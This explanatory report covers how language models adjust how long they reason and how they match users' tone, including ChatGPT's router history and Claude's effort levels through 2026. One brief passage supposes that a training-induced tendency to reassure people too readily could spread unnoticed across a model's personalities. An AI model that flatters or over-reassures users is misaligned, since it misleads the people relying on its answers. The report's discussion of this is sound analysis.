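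The number of remaining tokens is a questionable measure of difficulty because it reflects how long the model usually continues, including when it continues too long. But removing examples with redundant reasoning from the 600 problems made DyCon perform worse.

*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu et al., 2025) describes a way to speed up or slow down a model's reasoning within a response. A model's shortest responses tended to begin with "To" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing a 7-billion-weight model to start with "To" cut its responses to about a fifth of their length, but the model kept only 60% of its original accuracy. The researchers then found the direction in the model's activations that separates the fast style from the slow one. They shifted the activations towards the fast style in easy passages and the slow style in hard ones, judging difficulty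 by how much the early and late layers' predictions of the next token differed. This saved 8.6% of tokens on average and raised accuracy by 1.3%.

### Choosing before the reasoning starts

With early stopping, a model has to do some reasoning before it can detect that none was needed. Deciding at the start whether to reason would avoid that unnecessary reasoning, and product routers such as GPT-5's also decide in advance. Many open models write their reasoning between two markers. A developer can make such a model go straight to the answer by supplying both markers, either with nothing between them or with a stock sentence such as "Okay, I think I have finished thinking."

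Tan and colleagues tested whether early-stopping methods could also make this initial choice. Midway through the reasoning, a method can examine a partial solution and check whether trial answers have settled. At the start, it has only the question and the stock sentence, which is the same for every question, so it has to predict whether reasoning would help before any reasoning has been produced.

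The study tested seven methods for deciding when a model should reason, and compared them with always reasoning and never reasoning. It used three mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark. Methods that rely on prompts often failed. FlashThink, which uses a second model to judge whether the reasoning is sufficient, never let the model skip reasoning, so it saved nothing. Another method had the model rate its own confidence. A 7-billion-parameter model using this method skipped reasoning on 55% of the science questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.5% to 29.3%.

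Methods that use activations or token probabilities were safer but often saved little. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, DEER kept the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy but skipped reasoning on only 8.4% of problems, saving less than 5% of tokens. When Tu and colleagues used DEER midway through the reasoning, it saved much more on the same model and benchmark, 46% of tokens, but lost 2.2 points of accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies set their thresholds differently.

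Even these results are optimistic, because Tan and colleagues picked the best thresholds for DEER and similar methods by hand after seeing how each one performed. With the 7-billion-weight model, the best method still sometimes did worse than choosing at random. Skipping the reasoning step didn't work properly with a 32-billion-weight model, which often reasoned in its answer instead. On AIME 2025, it wrote 25% more tokens this way than when it reasoned normally.

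### Training a model to choose

Training can provide information that a single question doesn't contain, because the model can learn from thousands of examples which kinds of problem need reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, write the goal as

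utility = accuracy + γ × brevity,

where accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and brevity is a score that favours shorter output. The number γ sets how much accuracy a saving in length is worth, so it plays the role of the cost of waiting in the decision rule. The developer chooses one value of γ for all users.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, make the reward for brevity depend on the difficulty of the problem. Their algorithm works as follows.

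1. **Measure each problem.** A reference model attempts every training problem 16 times. The program stores the average number of tokens, τ, and a success score, α, equal to 0.9 times the share of attempts that were right. A high α means an easy problem.
2. **Try both modes.** The model in training also makes 16 attempts at each problem. A random choice makes it reason in about half of them and answer directly in the rest. Otherwise, a model that already reasons by habit would rarely try a direct answer.
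3. **Calculate the brevity factor, λ.** For a direct answer, λ = 1. For an attempt with reasoning, λ = exp(−α × tokens ÷ τ), which shrinks as the attempt gets longer and shrinks faster on easy problems.
4. **Calculate the reward.** A right answer earns 1 + 0.05λ − α, and a wrong one earns −α, so a short wrong answer gets no bonus.
5. **Compare across problems.** The program takes one attempt at each problem in the batch, subtracts the average reward of that group and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage. It repeats this for all 16 sets of attempts.
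6. **Update the weights.** Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It corrects for the forced mix of modes and limits the size of each change.

The rewards for two invented problems show the effect. The reference model solves the easy one every time, using 1,000 tokens on average, and solves the hard one 4 times in 16, using 8,000.

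| Attempt | Reward on the easy problem | Reward on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answered directly | 0.150 | 0.825 |
| Right, reasoning of average length | 0.120 | 0.815 |
| Right, reasoning twice as long | 0.108 | 0.807 |
| Wrong | −0.900 | −0.225 |

Reasoning at average length loses 0.030 of reward on the easy problem but only 0.010 on the hard one. Both amounts are far smaller than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer, which is at least 1. The reward therefore favours a direct answer only when it is almost as accurate as reasoning. In the earlier example, where thinking raised accuracy from 70% to 90%, this reward would favour thinking for both users, including the one who was better off with a quick answer.

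Shim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 40,000 competition problems. On MATH-500, the trained model reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems and over 70% of the hardest. Training cut average token use on the easiest problems from 1,199 to 619 and raised accuracy from 92.1% to 95.8%. On the hardest, it cut token use by a third, with almost the same accuracy.

On AIME 2024, the trained model reasoned about every problem but used 28% fewer tokens. The share of problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%. Much of that gain may have come from more mathematical training, because DeepScaleR-Preview, a model trained on the same problems without a direct-answer mode, scored 58% with fewer tokens. When2Think had a clearer advantage on the easiest MATH-500 problems, where it used half as many tokens as DeepScaleR-Preview. But it used 78%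 more tokens than the original model on a set of altered school problems, where accuracy rose by 6.3 points, and a 7-billion-weight version used slightly more on AIME.

Xu and colleagues address a different problem. Rewarding short answers can teach a model to avoid good long ones. A common training method compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Suppose four attempts are all correct, and the three short ones earn 1.2 each while the long one earns 1.0. The long attempt is below the average of 1.15, so training makes it less likely even though it was correct. Over many problems, this can push the model towards never reasoning.

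Their solution, called advantage shaping, first compares the attempts on correctness alone and then adds a small bonus to the advantage of each correct short attempt. In this example, training would favour the short attempts but wouldn't penalize the long one. The model chooses its mode in its first token, which has little influence on training when thousands of tokens follow, so Xu and colleagues also give that token ten times the normal weight.

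The table shows how often models trained by the two methods reason and how their results on AIME 2024 changed. When2Think's results are relative to the model before training, and a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts was right. Advantage shaping's results are relative to a version of the model that always reasons.

| Method and number of weights | Reasons on MATH-500 | Reasons on AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
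|---|---|---|---|---|
| When2Think, 1.5 billion | About 20% (easiest) to over 70% (hardest) | 100% | 46.0% to 56.0% | −28% |
| Advantage shaping, 1.5 billion | 30% | 96% | 25.7% to 28.1% | −35% |
| Advantage shaping, 7 billion | 22% | 88% | 65.6% to 69.2% | −41% |

Both methods need a program that can check answers, which a request for advice about a difficult colleague doesn't allow, so their training relies heavily on mathematics. What the models learned carried over to some other subjects with checkable answers. On graduate-level science questions, Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model skipped reasoning 31% of the time, used half as many tokens and gained 2.9 points in accuracy. When2Think also improved accuracy and saved tokens across 13 academic subjects, but its tendency to skip reasoning on easy mathematics mostly didn't carry over. It rarely used its direct mode, and even on the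 easy questions it reasoned only 4 percentage points less often than the original model.

### Adjusting thinking to the person

All these methods estimate the difficulty of the question or the model's progress on it, not how much a particular user values a right answer or minds waiting. No published method appears to set the thinking level from an individual user's behaviour. The closest work is on choosing which model answers the question.

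*Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) presents MetaRouter, a router that learns how a user weighs quality against price. It first shows the user answers from a large and a small model, and the user picks the one they prefer given the price. The router infers the user's preference from these choices and applies it to later questions. About six comparisons were enough for good performance. After 18, about 86% of the router's choices matched those of a router with perfect information. But the users were simulated and followed a fixed formula for trading quality against price, so real people would probably be harder to predict. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025), which also learns individual preferences between models, relied on simulated users too.

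Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, use a simpler signal, a yes or no after each reply indicating whether it satisfied the user. Their router tries to spend as little as possible while keeping the share of satisfactory replies above a target, such as 90%. It tracks how far it has fallen behind the target, favours models more likely to satisfy this user until it catches up, and then returns to cheaper ones. They prove that the method meets the target with high probability if a reliable backup model is available and satisfaction follows their statistical model.

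A developer could apply either method to thinking levels by treating low, medium and high effort as three models with different costs. The method would also have to account for the user's time, which Zeng and colleagues leave to future work. The system would need feedback on whether each answer was worth the wait, which a thumbs-up doesn't provide.

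## Automatic thinking levels in ChatGPT and Claude

In August 2025, OpenAI began automatically setting how much ChatGPT thinks about each message. By December 2026, only the Business plan still had this feature, apart from a few special cases. Anthropic still lets Claude decide how much to think about each message, within limits set by an effort level, but in 2026 it had to reverse a change to that level in its programming tool.

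### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). When GPT-5 launched, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that over 99% of free users had never used a reasoning model.

GPT-5 replaced the menu with a router and two main models. The faster one, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o and answered most questions. The other, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded the reasoning model o3 and answered the harder ones. The router chose between them mainly by the kind and complexity of the request, but also by phrases such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of both models took over.

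OpenAI trained the router continuously on users' switches between models, how often people preferred each response, and measured correctness. This evidence covers waiting time poorly. Someone who switches to a slower model is probably correcting the router, but someone who gives up waiting and closes the app leaves no switch to learn from. Measured correctness doesn't include waiting time, although the rule for deciding when to think has to weigh the two against each other.

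GPT-5's router failed immediately at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without warning. Users complained about losing control, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them about which model they were getting. Many also missed older models they had treated as friends, therapists or romantic partners. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed the routing. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI also added a menu with those three options within days, though Altman predicted that "most users will want Auto".

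Some of the trouble may be inherent in routing. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a company that sells AI software, told Goldman, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, compared perfecting a router to building Amazon's recommendation system, which takes many specialists years. The professor also suspected, but could not confirm, that ChatGPT was sending parts of one request to different models and joining answers that didn't quite agree.

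The router got more people to use reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said their use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of the two main paid plans. SemiAnalysis reports similar increases on the first day, sevenfold for free users and almost 3.5-fold for paying users. These figures don't measure whether the answers were better or whether users thought them worth the wait.

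### Removal from the free plan

With GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI made the automatic choice more complicated. The Instant model could decide whether to think before answering, the Thinking model could decide how long to think, and Auto chose between the two models. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, Willison found this more confusing than the original router.

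On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to Go, a $5 plan. Their messages then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected Thinking themselves. WIRED first reported the change, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes its reporting. One anonymous source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Daily use is one of OpenAI's main measures of success. The claim includes no figure, so the drop could have been small.

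OpenAI gave different reasons. In its release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, it described the change as a way "to maximize choice". But it also wrote that users could "still" select Thinking, so they apparently already had that choice, and the change only removed the automatic option. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on the two plans preferred the standard chat. It added that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

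Gizmodo emphasizes that the change saved OpenAI money, since many free users would never check which model was answering. The router had multiplied the use of expensive reasoning among people who pay little or nothing. These users were the first to lose the router, although SemiAnalysis had expected OpenAI to keep developing it for them as a way to identify and earn money from commercially valuable questions.

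### The slider and the Think button

Paying subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a configuration menu as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for choosing how much ChatGPT thinks. Free users got a Think button for harder questions. With the slider, the paid plans began using a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both instant and more considered answers. OpenAI had planned in August 2025 to merge its fast and reasoning models, and it had now done so, but users chose the thinking level themselves. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that moving the slider up should feel like the same model taking more time, not like switching to one with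 a different tone.

On September 14, OpenAI stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to Thinking, except for safety purposes, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). An October version of OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" won't change the thinking level on these plans. The GPT-5 router had used almost the same phrase as a signal to switch to the reasoning model.

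The table shows the arrangement in late 2026. The levels come from OpenAI's December version of the same page. The details of automatic switching for workplaces and universities come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.

| Plan | Levels a user can choose | Automatic switching to more thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Instant, Think | Removed in December 2025 |
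| Plus | Instant, Medium, High | For safety only |
| Pro | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | For safety only |
| Business | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Yes, while Instant is selected; users can turn it off |
| Enterprise and Edu | Up to the same five, depending on the administrator | Only in workspaces set up for medical routing; older models may also switch for safety or personal finance |

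In ChatGPT Business, automatic reasoning can use up a person's reasoning allowance even though the menu still shows "Instant". ChatGPT can also lower the thinking level automatically. When a user on the $200 Pro plan reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, regardless of the question.

Since October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, then add what it finds. A user who needs only a quick answer can read the beginning without waiting for the rest, so a wrong guess about how much thinking they wanted does less harm.

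### Claude's adaptive thinking

Claude decides whether each request needs thinking, without a separate router. During a task that uses tools, such as searching files or running code, it can also think between steps. A developer sets an effort level, which makes Claude more or less likely to think. Anthropic describes five levels, though not every model offers them all.

| Effort level | What Claude does |
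|---|---|
| Low | Thinks as little as possible and skips it on simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks a moderate amount and may skip it on simple questions |
| High (the default) | Almost always thinks, and thinks deeply on complex tasks |
| Xhigh | Always thinks deeply and explores at length |
| Max | Always thinks, with no limit on depth |

At the default level, Claude mostly decides how long to think. It rarely skips thinking except at the two lowest levels.

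The effort level doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. A developer can set a firm limit on the total output, but thinking counts towards it, so a model that thinks too long may reach the limit before it finishes the answer.

Instructions in the prompt can also affect whether Claude thinks before answering. A developer can use the system prompt to set guidance for the whole conversation, such as telling Claude to think only when this will meaningfully improve the answer and to respond directly when in doubt. In a single message, adding "Answer directly without deliberating." discourages thinking, and asking Claude to think hard encourages it. The effect can depend on the exact wording, so Anthropic advises developers who want less thinking to lower the effort level first, and to test any change on a sample of their own traffic.

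Adjusting the effort level for every message can be expensive. The app resends the whole conversation with each message, so Anthropic keeps a cache, a stored copy of the work already done on earlier text, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. The cache works only if the earlier text is unchanged. Anthropic inserts the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level changes the text and makes the cache useless for that request.

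Suppose that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of $8 per million input tokens, reading a 200,000-token conversation from the cache would cost 16 cents, and processing it again would cost $1.60. If lowering the effort for one message meant processing the conversation again, it would add $1.44 to the input cost. Using 20,000 fewer thinking tokens, at $40 per million, would save only 80 cents. Under these assumptions, lowering the effort saves money only in conversations shorter than about 111,000 tokens.

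Anthropic recommends choosing one effort level for a conversation and adjusting it with sentences in individual messages. Adding a sentence to the newest message leaves the earlier text unchanged, so the cache still works. A system that adapted to its user could add such sentences itself, though the effect would be less predictable.

### The Claude Code default

In February 2026, Anthropic added the model Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read, write and run code on a programmer's computer. Anthropic set the default effort to high. Some users then complained that Claude occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and that it used too many tokens.

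In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort produced slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and let users do more before reaching their usage limits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default for everyone, without inferring what each user wanted, and explained the change in a message inside the program.

Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible with notices at startup and a selector beside the conversation, but most users still kept the medium default, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After more complaints, the company restored high effort as the default on April 7 and called the earlier decision "the wrong tradeoff". Users had said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower the effort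 for simple tasks. When Anthropic published its account later that month, the default was xhigh for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

Two other faults in Claude Code caused some of the complaints that spring. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, after the default had been restored, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

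The lower default is a poor explanation for some of the best-known complaints. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, Claude had begun to edit code after reading less of it, and the tool was "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But this shift began in late February, before the default changed. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably based in part on a misreading of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning without reducing it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained of sloppy work at max effort, which a lower default couldn't have caused.

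Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had lowered the default effort level to save it. Nolan notes that the company had had outages and tightened its usage limits at busy times. Anthropic denied degrading its models to cope with demand, and Cherny said that the lower default was a response to complaints about token use. Both reasons could have played a part, since using fewer tokens helps users stay within their limits and also saves computing power.

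### Control, quality or speed?

These reversals may have happened because people want to control the thinking level themselves. Users complained about losing control when the router arrived, and OpenAI eventually gave them a slider. But much of the anger in August 2025 was about losing GPT-4o, not about how long a model thinks. Most people also don't use a control when they have one. Hardly any free users chose a reasoning model before the router arrived, though The Decoder suggests that most didn't know the models differed. Most Claude Code users kept medium effort even after Anthropic pointed out the alternatives.

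The retirement of automatic switching in September 2026 is also hard to explain this way. On Plus and Pro, it was already an option in a menu, so users could still choose by hand. Removing it left them with less choice.

The other explanation is that the automatic choice was poor or too slow, and there is better evidence that it was too slow. The router was faulty at launch, but none of these accounts measures how often it chose the wrong model after OpenAI repaired it. The reported loss of daily users was a result of waiting, and a router could cause that even if it correctly identified every question that would benefit from reasoning. OpenAI had also added an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short, which it would have had little reason to do if users were happy to wait. The earlier finding that people tolerated 20-second delays is consistent with this, because reasoning models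 could take several minutes.

Cost probably contributed, especially on the free plan, but it doesn't explain everything. Some Enterprise customers pay for the tokens they use, so automatic reasoning would bring OpenAI more revenue from them, yet most Enterprise workspaces lost the feature too.

Free ChatGPT users reportedly left because the assistant thought for too long, while Claude Code users complained when theirs thought less. The decision rule would predict this difference if a casual question is worth only a short wait and a mistake in a large program can waste an afternoon. Both companies ended up with defaults that suit each product's typical user, fast for everyday chat and thorough for programming. These defaults will still be wrong for a free user with a difficult medical question, or a programmer who wants to rename a file.

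Learning individual preferences from the settings people choose would be difficult because so few people change them. A system that treated every unchanged setting as a sign of satisfaction would have recorded medium effort as right for most Claude Code users, although some may have noticed worse answers without connecting them to the setting.

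## Adjusting tone, length and style to the user

Suppose a user types "hey can u shorten this, its way too long lol". An assistant might reply in the same casual tone for any of four reasons. The model may match the tone without being told to, because it tends to write text that fits the text before it. Separate software may measure the style of the user's messages and write an instruction for the next reply, such as "use a casual tone". The app may add a stored profile to the prompt, with a note that this user likes short, informal answers. Or an engineer may adjust the model's activations to make its writing more casual.

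| Method | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted drift | Only the conversation | Nobody chooses which features the model copies, or how closely |
| Measured style | Software that analyses recent messages, and enough text to measure | A few short messages give an unstable reading, so the tone keeps changing |
| Stored profile | Saved preferences or a chosen setting | The profile goes out of date, or the model stops following it |
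| Shifted activations | Access to the model's internal numbers, and examples of each style | The shift can change other things about the reply |

Of these methods, shifting activations appears to be the least tested for tone. Only someone who runs the model can do it, so developers who rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't. The edits can also have side effects. When Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute in a model's representation of its user, they disturbed others. Shifting activations to make a model write more casually might similarly make it less precise.

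### Unprompted matching

People tend to copy the style of whoever they are talking to, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this convergence. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) looked for the same tendency in eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They tested a version of each model that had only been pretrained and a version further trained to follow instructions.

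The researchers gave each of the 16 versions at least the first five turns of an English conversation from film scripts, radio interviews or everyday dialogues by language learners, and had it take over one speaker's part. They then compared the model's line with the human speaker's line at that point and with a random line from the same collection.

They measured length, names, reused words and function words (common words such as pronouns, articles and negations). The length score was 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two lines. A 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 1 − 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, and a reply of equal length scores 1. The table shows the number of combinations of model and collection, out of 48, in which the model matched the previous line significantly more closely.

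| Feature | Closer than a random line | Closer than the human speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 | 30 |
| Reusing the previous line's words | 41 | 38 |
| Repeating its names | 48 | 17 |
| Function words | 44 | 5 to 27, depending on the type of word |

The models therefore matched the other speaker in almost every setting, often more than a person would. But chat assistants use instruction-trained models, which generally matched less. The instruction-trained Llama models matched function words at close to the human level, and the Gemma ones were often below it. The exception was names, which instruction-trained models repeated more than people did.

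Some of the matching is coincidental. The largest Llama model without instruction training used words such as "some" and "many" less than people did, whether or not the previous line contained one, so it matched the many lines without them. The researchers also capped replies at 40 tokens, so the length result doesn't show that a chatbot would shorten a 400-word answer for a terse user.

Blevins and colleagues suspect that models match a user's style because of pretraining. Most documents keep to one style, often because they have a single author, so a model that learns to continue documents also learns to continue their style. People match each other's style partly for social reasons, but a model can produce similar text without having those reasons.

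Real chats show the same pattern. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed WildChat conversations in eight languages and measured how much more often than usual a speaker used a feature just after the other speaker had used it. ChatGPT matched its users more than they matched it in all eight languages. In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 on function words and 0.442 on common nouns, while its users scored 0.035 and 0.141. People talking to each other scored 0.02 to 0.04 on function words and 0.10 to 0.13 on nouns. However, the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

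The difference on nouns is probably inflated, because a long reply has more room to repeat a user's nouns. Exchanges in the English ChatGPT logs average about 430 tokens, compared with 28 and 40 in the two human collections.

Users matched ChatGPT's style about as much as people match each other's. By the time software measures a user's style, it has therefore already moved slightly towards the assistant's.

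### The Adaptation Paradox

Deliberate matching can go wrong even when the software works. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) recruited 185 adults in the United States and analysed results from 162, excluding the others mostly because of technical errors. Each person had a ten-minute, open-ended conversation with a companion chatbot running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

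The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions, with about 27 people in each. The conditions combined two styles with three avatar options for the chatbot: no avatar, an animal picture that the participant chose from a gallery of seven, or a picture generated from the participant's own description, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses".

In the fixed style, the chatbot had a single instruction to be helpful, friendly and moderately formal. In the matched style, the software repeated these steps before every reply.

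1. Measure the use of pronouns, articles, prepositions and other function words in the user's last five messages.
2. Turn the result into a description, such as "informal and social".
3. Write a matching instruction, such as one to adopt a casual, friendly and social tone, and place it before the system prompt.

Participants didn't know which style their chatbot used. Afterwards, they rated it on seven main scales, each from 1 to 5. The table gives the effect of style on each rating. The effect size, ω², estimates the share of variation in ratings that style accounts for, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if style had no effect.

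| Rating | ω² | p |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| Human-likeness | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| Personalization | 0.019 | 0.046 |
| Trust | 0.016 | 0.056 |
| Engagement | 0.013 | 0.072 |
| Rapport | 0.011 | 0.093 |
| Social presence | 0.006 | 0.151 |

The fixed style scored higher than the matched style on satisfaction, human-likeness and personalization. Brandt and Wang put the difference in satisfaction at 0.35 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Participants also rated how well the chatbot had adapted to the way they talked. The fixed style averaged 4.14 even though it had no adaptation software, while the matched style averaged 3.74, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations (p = 0.003).

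The evidence that matching made the chatbot worse is weaker than the p-values suggest. Even if matching had no real effect, there would be about a 30% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 across seven independent ratings. Brandt and Wang corrected for this in an analysis of conversation topics, but the same correction would leave none of the seven style results significant. It is safer to conclude that matching didn't help and that people didn't recognize it as adaptation.

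The chat logs may help explain why. Averaged over the conversation, the two versions matched their users about equally well, so the software's repeated rewriting of the chatbot's instructions added little. Matching did fade over time in the fixed version, while it held steady in the other. The fixed version may have done so well because the model copies its users to some extent even when it isn't told to.

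Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes made the chatbot seem unstable. They also think users noticed the style changing but couldn't tell why. The method makes instability likely. If each message has eight words, five messages contain only 40, so one extra "I" raises the measured rate of pronouns by 2.5 percentage points, which could be enough to turn "formal" into "informal". But Brandt and Wang's explanation came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment didn't vary stability separately.

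People may also simply have liked the fixed style, which was always friendly, whereas matching a curt user could make the chatbot curt. *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one, neither of which adapted, in a task that involved finding an embassy on a map. People were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot and succeeded more often with it. People given plain written directions and no chatbot were the most successful.

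The avatar results gave some support for letting users make visible choices. Rapport averaged 3.96 among people who designed an avatar and 3.53 among those who picked one from the gallery, but neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar.

Brandt and Wang cite two other studies that found benefits from matching. Spillner and Wenig (2021) found that a chatbot that aligned its language with the user's made a task feel less demanding. Hoegen and colleagues (2019) found that matching increased trust, particularly among people with a considerate, less involved way of talking. Matching may help more when people have a task to finish than when they are chatting for company. Its effect may also depend on the method, and Brandt and Wang tested only one, with one small model. Ten minutes is also too short to show whether people would get used to the changes or come to value them.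 Brandt and Wang recommend that developers who want matching limit the size of each change, spread it over several replies and show users what is happening.

### Presets and stored instructions

A preset avoids these shifts because the user chooses a style once and the app keeps it. OpenAI added "Friendly", "Efficient", "Professional", "Candid" and "Quirky" to ChatGPT's existing presets, which included "Cynic" and "Nerd", in November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The separate menus for warmth and other characteristics followed in December. When a user asks for code or an email draft, OpenAI intends the result to suit the request rather than the preset.

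Presets don't adjust when a user wants different styles at different times. When OpenAI introduced the new presets, it acknowledged that preferences vary "from person to person and even from conversation to conversation". Someone who likes jokes while planning a party may not want them in an answer about a biopsy.

A model can also stop following a style instruction partway through a conversation. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) told five voice models to keep to a style, such as speaking sadly or quickly, throughout four-turn conversations. GPT-4o mini's success rate at speaking sadly fell by an average of 65 percentage points after the first turn. The rates for GPT-4o and Gemini Live fell by 14 to 27 points for anger and sadness.

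The models could still repeat the instruction when asked, so they hadn't lost access to it. In one open model, the share of attention on the instruction fell from over 8% in the first turn to under 0.6% in the fourth. Having the model recall the instruction reduced the problem. The instruction was less effective in the system prompt than in the user's message, which is a drawback for products that put stored preferences in the system prompt. A comparison system that received the style instruction every turn lost no more than 3 points on emotion, though it also used a separate speech generator. These results are for voices, and written tone may last longer.

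Stored instructions can also become wrong when the company changes the model. In its guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI advises developers to revisit prompts that say "be concise", because the model already writes more concisely by default (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). An instruction that used to shorten answers to a comfortable length might now make them too short. Some users also objected when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, calling the change painful and the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

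Training a model for one preset can affect the others. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for the "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit still spread to responses for people who had never chosen Nerdy, and OpenAI removed the personality in March 2026. A tendency to reassure people too readily could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than goblins.

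### ChatGPT's automatic adjustments in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to sound more measured and match its tone better to the conversation. Altman called the update "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

A larger change came on May 5, when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model. It makes more use of past chats, uploaded files and connected Gmail accounts, and decides when doing so would improve an answer. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first. Go and free users got it in June, though free users' answers draw on fewer past chats.

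OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) gives the example of a user in San Francisco who asks for a new tea place. The previous model lists well-known shops across the city. GPT-5.5 Instant mentions the tea house the user already visits and their apparent preference for Taiwanese teas over sugary drinks, then recommends places to match. OpenAI's release figures cover factual errors and other measures of ability, but not whether people preferred the personalized answers.

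OpenAI also added "memory sources", which lists the saved memories and past chats used for a personalized answer and lets the user correct or delete them. This makes the adaptation easier to understand, as Brandt and Wang recommend. But the list can be incomplete. ChatGPT may search many past chats and show only the most relevant ones, so a user who deletes everything on the list may not have removed the cause of an odd answer.

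A later update was meant to help GPT-5.5 Instant identify the goal behind a question and change its approach when a user pushes back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want*.

The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol adjusts the level of detail to the question. Quick questions should get direct answers, and planning or research should get fuller ones. In LikeBench, GPT-5 gave long answers to users who wanted short ones. The update only partly solves this problem, because complicated questions still get long answers. In November, OpenAI released another version for everyday conversation, this time of GPT-6.2 Sol (Europa Press, *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas*, 2026).

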